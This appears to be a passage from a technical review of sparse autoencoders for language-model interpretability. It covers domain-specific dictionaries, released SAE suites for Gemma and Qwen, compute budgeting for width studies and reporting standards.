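A small dictionary can include rarer features if it only has to cover one subject. Suppose a disease is mentioned once per million tokens of web text but once per 10,000 tokens of medical text. By the frequency rule from Claude 3 Sonnet, an SAE would need about a million alive latents for an even chance of having one for the disease if it were trained on web text, but about 10,000 if it were trained on medical text.

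In *Resurrecting the Salmon*, O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025) trained JumpReLU SAEs on about 195,000 medical questions and answers, mostly from examinations. They used layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, with widths from 16,384 to about a million. On medical text, the medical SAEs explained about 15% to 20% more variance than Gemma Scope SAEs, although they had trained on only 49 million tokens, compared with 4 billion for the narrowest Gemma Scope SAEs. Their remaining error was also harder to predict with a linear map, as we would expect if they had missed fewer features.

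The medical SAE's latents included ones for infectious mononucleosis, loss of taste and fractures of the femur. Several of the Gemma Scope latents that O'Neill and colleagues list for comparison responded to ordinary words such as "often" and "get". Both sets of latents had high automated interpretability scores, so the scores didn't reflect how much more useful the medical latents would be to a doctor. The interpretability comparison also favoured the medical SAE, which had 65,000 latents, while the SAE it was compared with had 32,000.

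These results suggest that an SAE can miss rare concepts because it has seen too few examples, even when the subject model represents them well. But the researchers put every question into the same format, so part of the better reconstruction could come from the SAE learning the style of examination questions. Testing the SAEs on hospital notes, or looking for the same list of diseases in both dictionaries, would help separate the two explanations.

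The widest medical SAE had only 47 training tokens per latent. It may still reconstruct activations well on similar questions, but the experiments on training length give little reason to trust its individual latents.

A narrow dictionary may miss things outside its training text. *Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words* (2025) compared SAEs for GPT-2 small on a test of words with several meanings. At all three expansion factors, SAEs trained on the test's own kind of text had higher precision, while those trained on general text had higher recall. A medical SAE therefore can't support a claim about how common medical features are among all of a model's features, but it can support the claim that Gemma represents a particular disease, provided the latent also works on other medical text.

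### Using a released suite

Researchers with a small budget can download an SAE that they could not afford to train. A million-latent Gemma Scope SAE on Gemma 2 2B took about $4.6 \times 10^{20}$ operations to train, but running 10 million tokens through it takes only about $10^{17}$. However, researchers who use it have to accept the developers' choice of layers, widths and training text.

The Qwen team's *Qwen-Scope* (2026) covers seven models from the Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 families. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a smaller suite for the chat-tuned versions of Qwen3. The table compares both with Gemma Scope 2.

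| Suite | Subject models | Widths | Where the SAEs are attached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope 2 | Gemma 3, 270M to 27B, base and chat-tuned | 16,000 and 262,000 at every layer, up to a million at four depths | residual stream, attention and MLP outputs |
| Qwen-Scope | seven models, 1.7B to 35B, all but one of them base models | one width for each ordinary model, two for each mixture-of-experts model | residual stream, every layer |
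| Qwen3-Instruct SAE | 1.7B, 4B and 8B, chat-tuned | 16,000 and 65,000 for the 1.7B model | residual stream, attention and MLP outputs, but only some residual-stream layers for 8B |

Gemma Scope 2 is the best of the three for studying width, but only at the four depths where it has a full range of SAEs. Other layers have SAEs at just two widths, which is too few to test the shape of a trend.

*Qwen-Scope* uses an expansion factor of 16 for all its ordinary models, so it can help test whether larger models need a larger expansion factor. However, the largest of these models is the only one whose SAEs were trained on a chat-tuned version, so comparisons with the smaller models mix the effects of size and tuning. *Qwen-Scope* is a poor choice for studying width because the SAEs for its mixture-of-experts models have either 32,000 latents with $k=50$ or 128,000 with $k=100$, and any difference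 between them could come from the width or from $k$.

Private training data can be another obstacle. The Qwen team used in-house text, so outsiders can't train a matching SAE with another seed or a smaller width. The team also filtered out extremely large activations, which occurred mostly on the first token of a sequence. The text used by He and colleagues is easier to reproduce because it comes from FineWeb-Edu, a public collection of educational web pages.

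Some released SAEs may also work badly. In the Qwen3-Instruct suite, the SAEs with 65,000 latents on the attention output at layer 2 of the 1.7B model explained relatively little variance. The researchers suspect feature splitting and training difficulties but haven't tested either explanation. Anyone using a single released SAE should compare it with neighbouring ones before drawing a conclusion about width or layer.

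Despite these limits, a suite can be enough for a positive finding. He et al. used one latent to make Qwen3-4B refuse requests. In one prompt set, refusals rose from 69% to 95% on harmful prompts and from 3% to 52% on harmless ones, so the latent controlled refusal in general more than the model's ability to recognise harm.

### One wide run or a ladder

Suppose a researcher has $10^{19}$ operations to study how some property of SAEs changes with width. The subject model is Gemma 2 2B and the SAE is attached at the middle layer, where $d$ is 2,304. Producing an activation takes about 2 billion operations, and training an SAE on it takes $12nd$, or about $27{,}648\,n$. If several SAEs train side by side on the same activations, $N$ tokens cost

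$$N\left(2\times 10^9 + 27{,}648\sum n\right)$$

where the sum is over the SAEs. Keeping a fifth of the budget for tuning and evaluation leaves $8 \times 10^{18}$ operations, which could pay for either of these designs:

| | One wide run | Ladder |
|---|---|---|
| Widths | 262,144 | 8,192, 32,768 and 131,072 |
| Seeds per width | 1 | 2 |
| Operations per token | 9.2 billion | 11.5 billion |
| Training tokens per SAE | 865 million | 695 million |
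| Tokens per latent in the widest SAE | 3,300 | 5,300 |

The ladder has one fewer doubling of width and uses a fifth fewer tokens, but it includes three widths, two seeds at each, and a better-trained widest SAE. Together, the six SAEs need about 25 GB for weights, gradients and optimiser state, so they fit on one large GPU with the language model. If each run generated its own activations, the budget would cover only 372 million tokens per SAE.

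The single run is better for finding a rare concept. By the frequency rule, its threshold is half that of the ladder's widest SAE if all the latents stay alive. But you can't tell from one run how results change with width, or how much of the result is due to the seed.

To use the ladder, the researcher fits a trend to the two narrower widths and writes down a prediction before looking at the widest. Each width is four times the previous one, so a power law without a floor changes the score by the same ratio at each step. If $\bar y_1$ and $\bar y_2$ are the average scores at the two narrower widths, the prediction for the widest is

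$$\hat y_3 = \frac{\bar y_2^{\,2}}{\bar y_1}$$

The comparison with the real result has to allow for differences between seeds. Let $s$ be the relative standard deviation between seeds, assumed equal at every width. The prediction counts $\bar y_2$ twice, so it is noisier than a single average. Combining the noise in all three averages gives a standard deviation of $\sqrt{3}\,s$ for the miss. With $s$ estimated from three pairs of runs, a miss is significant at the 5% level only if it exceeds about

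$$3.18\,\sqrt{3}\,s \approx 5.5\,s$$

For example, OpenAI's joint law for GPT-4 gives errors of 0.544, 0.474 and 0.419 at these widths when $k=32$. A trend without a floor, fitted to the first two, predicts 0.414 for the third. The law's value is 1.2% higher, so the ladder could detect the floor only if $s$ were below about 0.2%.

A series of small runs at increasing sizes may be enough to show a trend in reconstruction. Two of chanind-goodfire's runs with identical settings differed by only 0.0001 in explained variance, or less than 0.1% of the unexplained share. Their sparse probing scores differed by 0.0084, about half the range of scores between 32,768 and 524,288 latents. A series that used sparse probing would therefore probably show no trend even if there were one, so researchers should check how noisy a measure is before spending their budget on it.

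A failed prediction can have more than one cause. Every SAE in the ladder is trained on the same number of tokens, so the narrowest has 85,000 tokens per latent and the widest has 5,300. If the widest is still improving when the run ends, the prediction may have failed because that SAE had too few training tokens for its width. Plotting each score during training would help show whether it was still improving.

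If the prediction is correct, the researcher can cautiously extrapolate perhaps one more step, to about 524,000 latents, for the same measure, layer and model. A correct prediction is much weaker evidence about an SAE with 16 million latents. The researcher can then check whether the trend runs in the same direction in Gemma Scope's SAEs at the same layer, which have up to a million latents. This check would use about 1% of the budget, whereas training the widest of those SAEs would take 46 times the budget. The absolute scores might not match, because the architecture and training text would differ.

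Comparing two SAE designs in this way needs twelve runs, which leaves about 380 million tokens for each. The comparison is useful because it shows whether the gap between the designs grows, shrinks or reverses as the SAEs get wider. A researcher who can't do that many runs can drop the widest size and still compare seeds, but can't then test the trend.

### What a paper should report

Explained variance needs more context than most papers give. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, studied ten language models in which a few enormous activation values make one direction account for 70% to 99.9% of the variance at the middle layer. An SAE can score well by reconstructing that direction and doing badly on everything else. If the direction holds a share $w$ of the variance and the SAE reconstructs it almost perfectly, then

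$$\text{error on the rest} \approx \frac{\text{total error}}{1-w}$$

Small SAEs trained on Qwen-2.5-7B, with four latents per dimension, explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33% of the variance outside the main direction unexplained. The problem also appears in released SAEs. In Gemma Scope 2, the relative error outside the main direction was about 2.1 times the overall relative error.

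A single direction that holds most of the variance could hide a difference between two SAEs. At layer 8 of GPT-2, Mudide and colleagues' TopK SAE explained 98.9% of the variance in the residual stream and their Switch SAE explained 98.7%. Delisle and Tan found that one direction held 97% of the variance at GPT-2's middle layer. If the same were true of Mudide and colleagues' activations, the gap of 0.2 percentage points would be about 7 points when measured on the other 3% of the variance.

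The dominant direction also affects which latents look important. In the five worst-affected models, Delisle and Tan ranked latents by how much switching each one off worsened the model's predictions. Depending on the model, an average of 43.5 to 48 of the top 50 had no match in a run with another seed, compared with 19 to 27 of a random 50. Different runs had reconstructed the dominant direction from different groups of latents. When the researchers removed that direction before training and added it back to the reconstruction, 73% to 99.5% of the affected models' top 50 reappeared.

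This seems to conflict with the finding by Gerasimov and colleagues that unstable latents matter little to GPT-2. But the latents that reconstruct the dominant direction make up only about 1% of the dictionary. Across all latents, Delisle and Tan found a weak positive correlation between importance and reproducibility. A paper that describes only the few most important latents from one seed is therefore at particular risk of reporting latents that other seeds would not reproduce.

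For readers to judge how far a result might reach, a paper should report:

- the exact subject model, whether it is a base or chat-tuned version, the layer, the place of attachment and the dimension of the activations;
- the width, the number of alive latents, and the measured L0 as well as the target;
- the number of training tokens and unique activations, the source of the text, the length of the passages and any tokens left out;
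- the number of seeds, whether they changed the data order as well as the initial weights, and the spread of every score;
- the learning rates and other settings tried for each method at each width, with the compute used for failed runs and sweeps;
- the numerical precision of the weights and optimiser;
- explained variance with and without the direction of greatest variance;
- scores for a random baseline of the same width, if the paper claims that the SAE has learned the model's features;
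- the frequency in the training text of any concept that the SAE appears to lack;
- which runs the researchers used to fit a trend, which they held out, and what they predicted before seeing the result.
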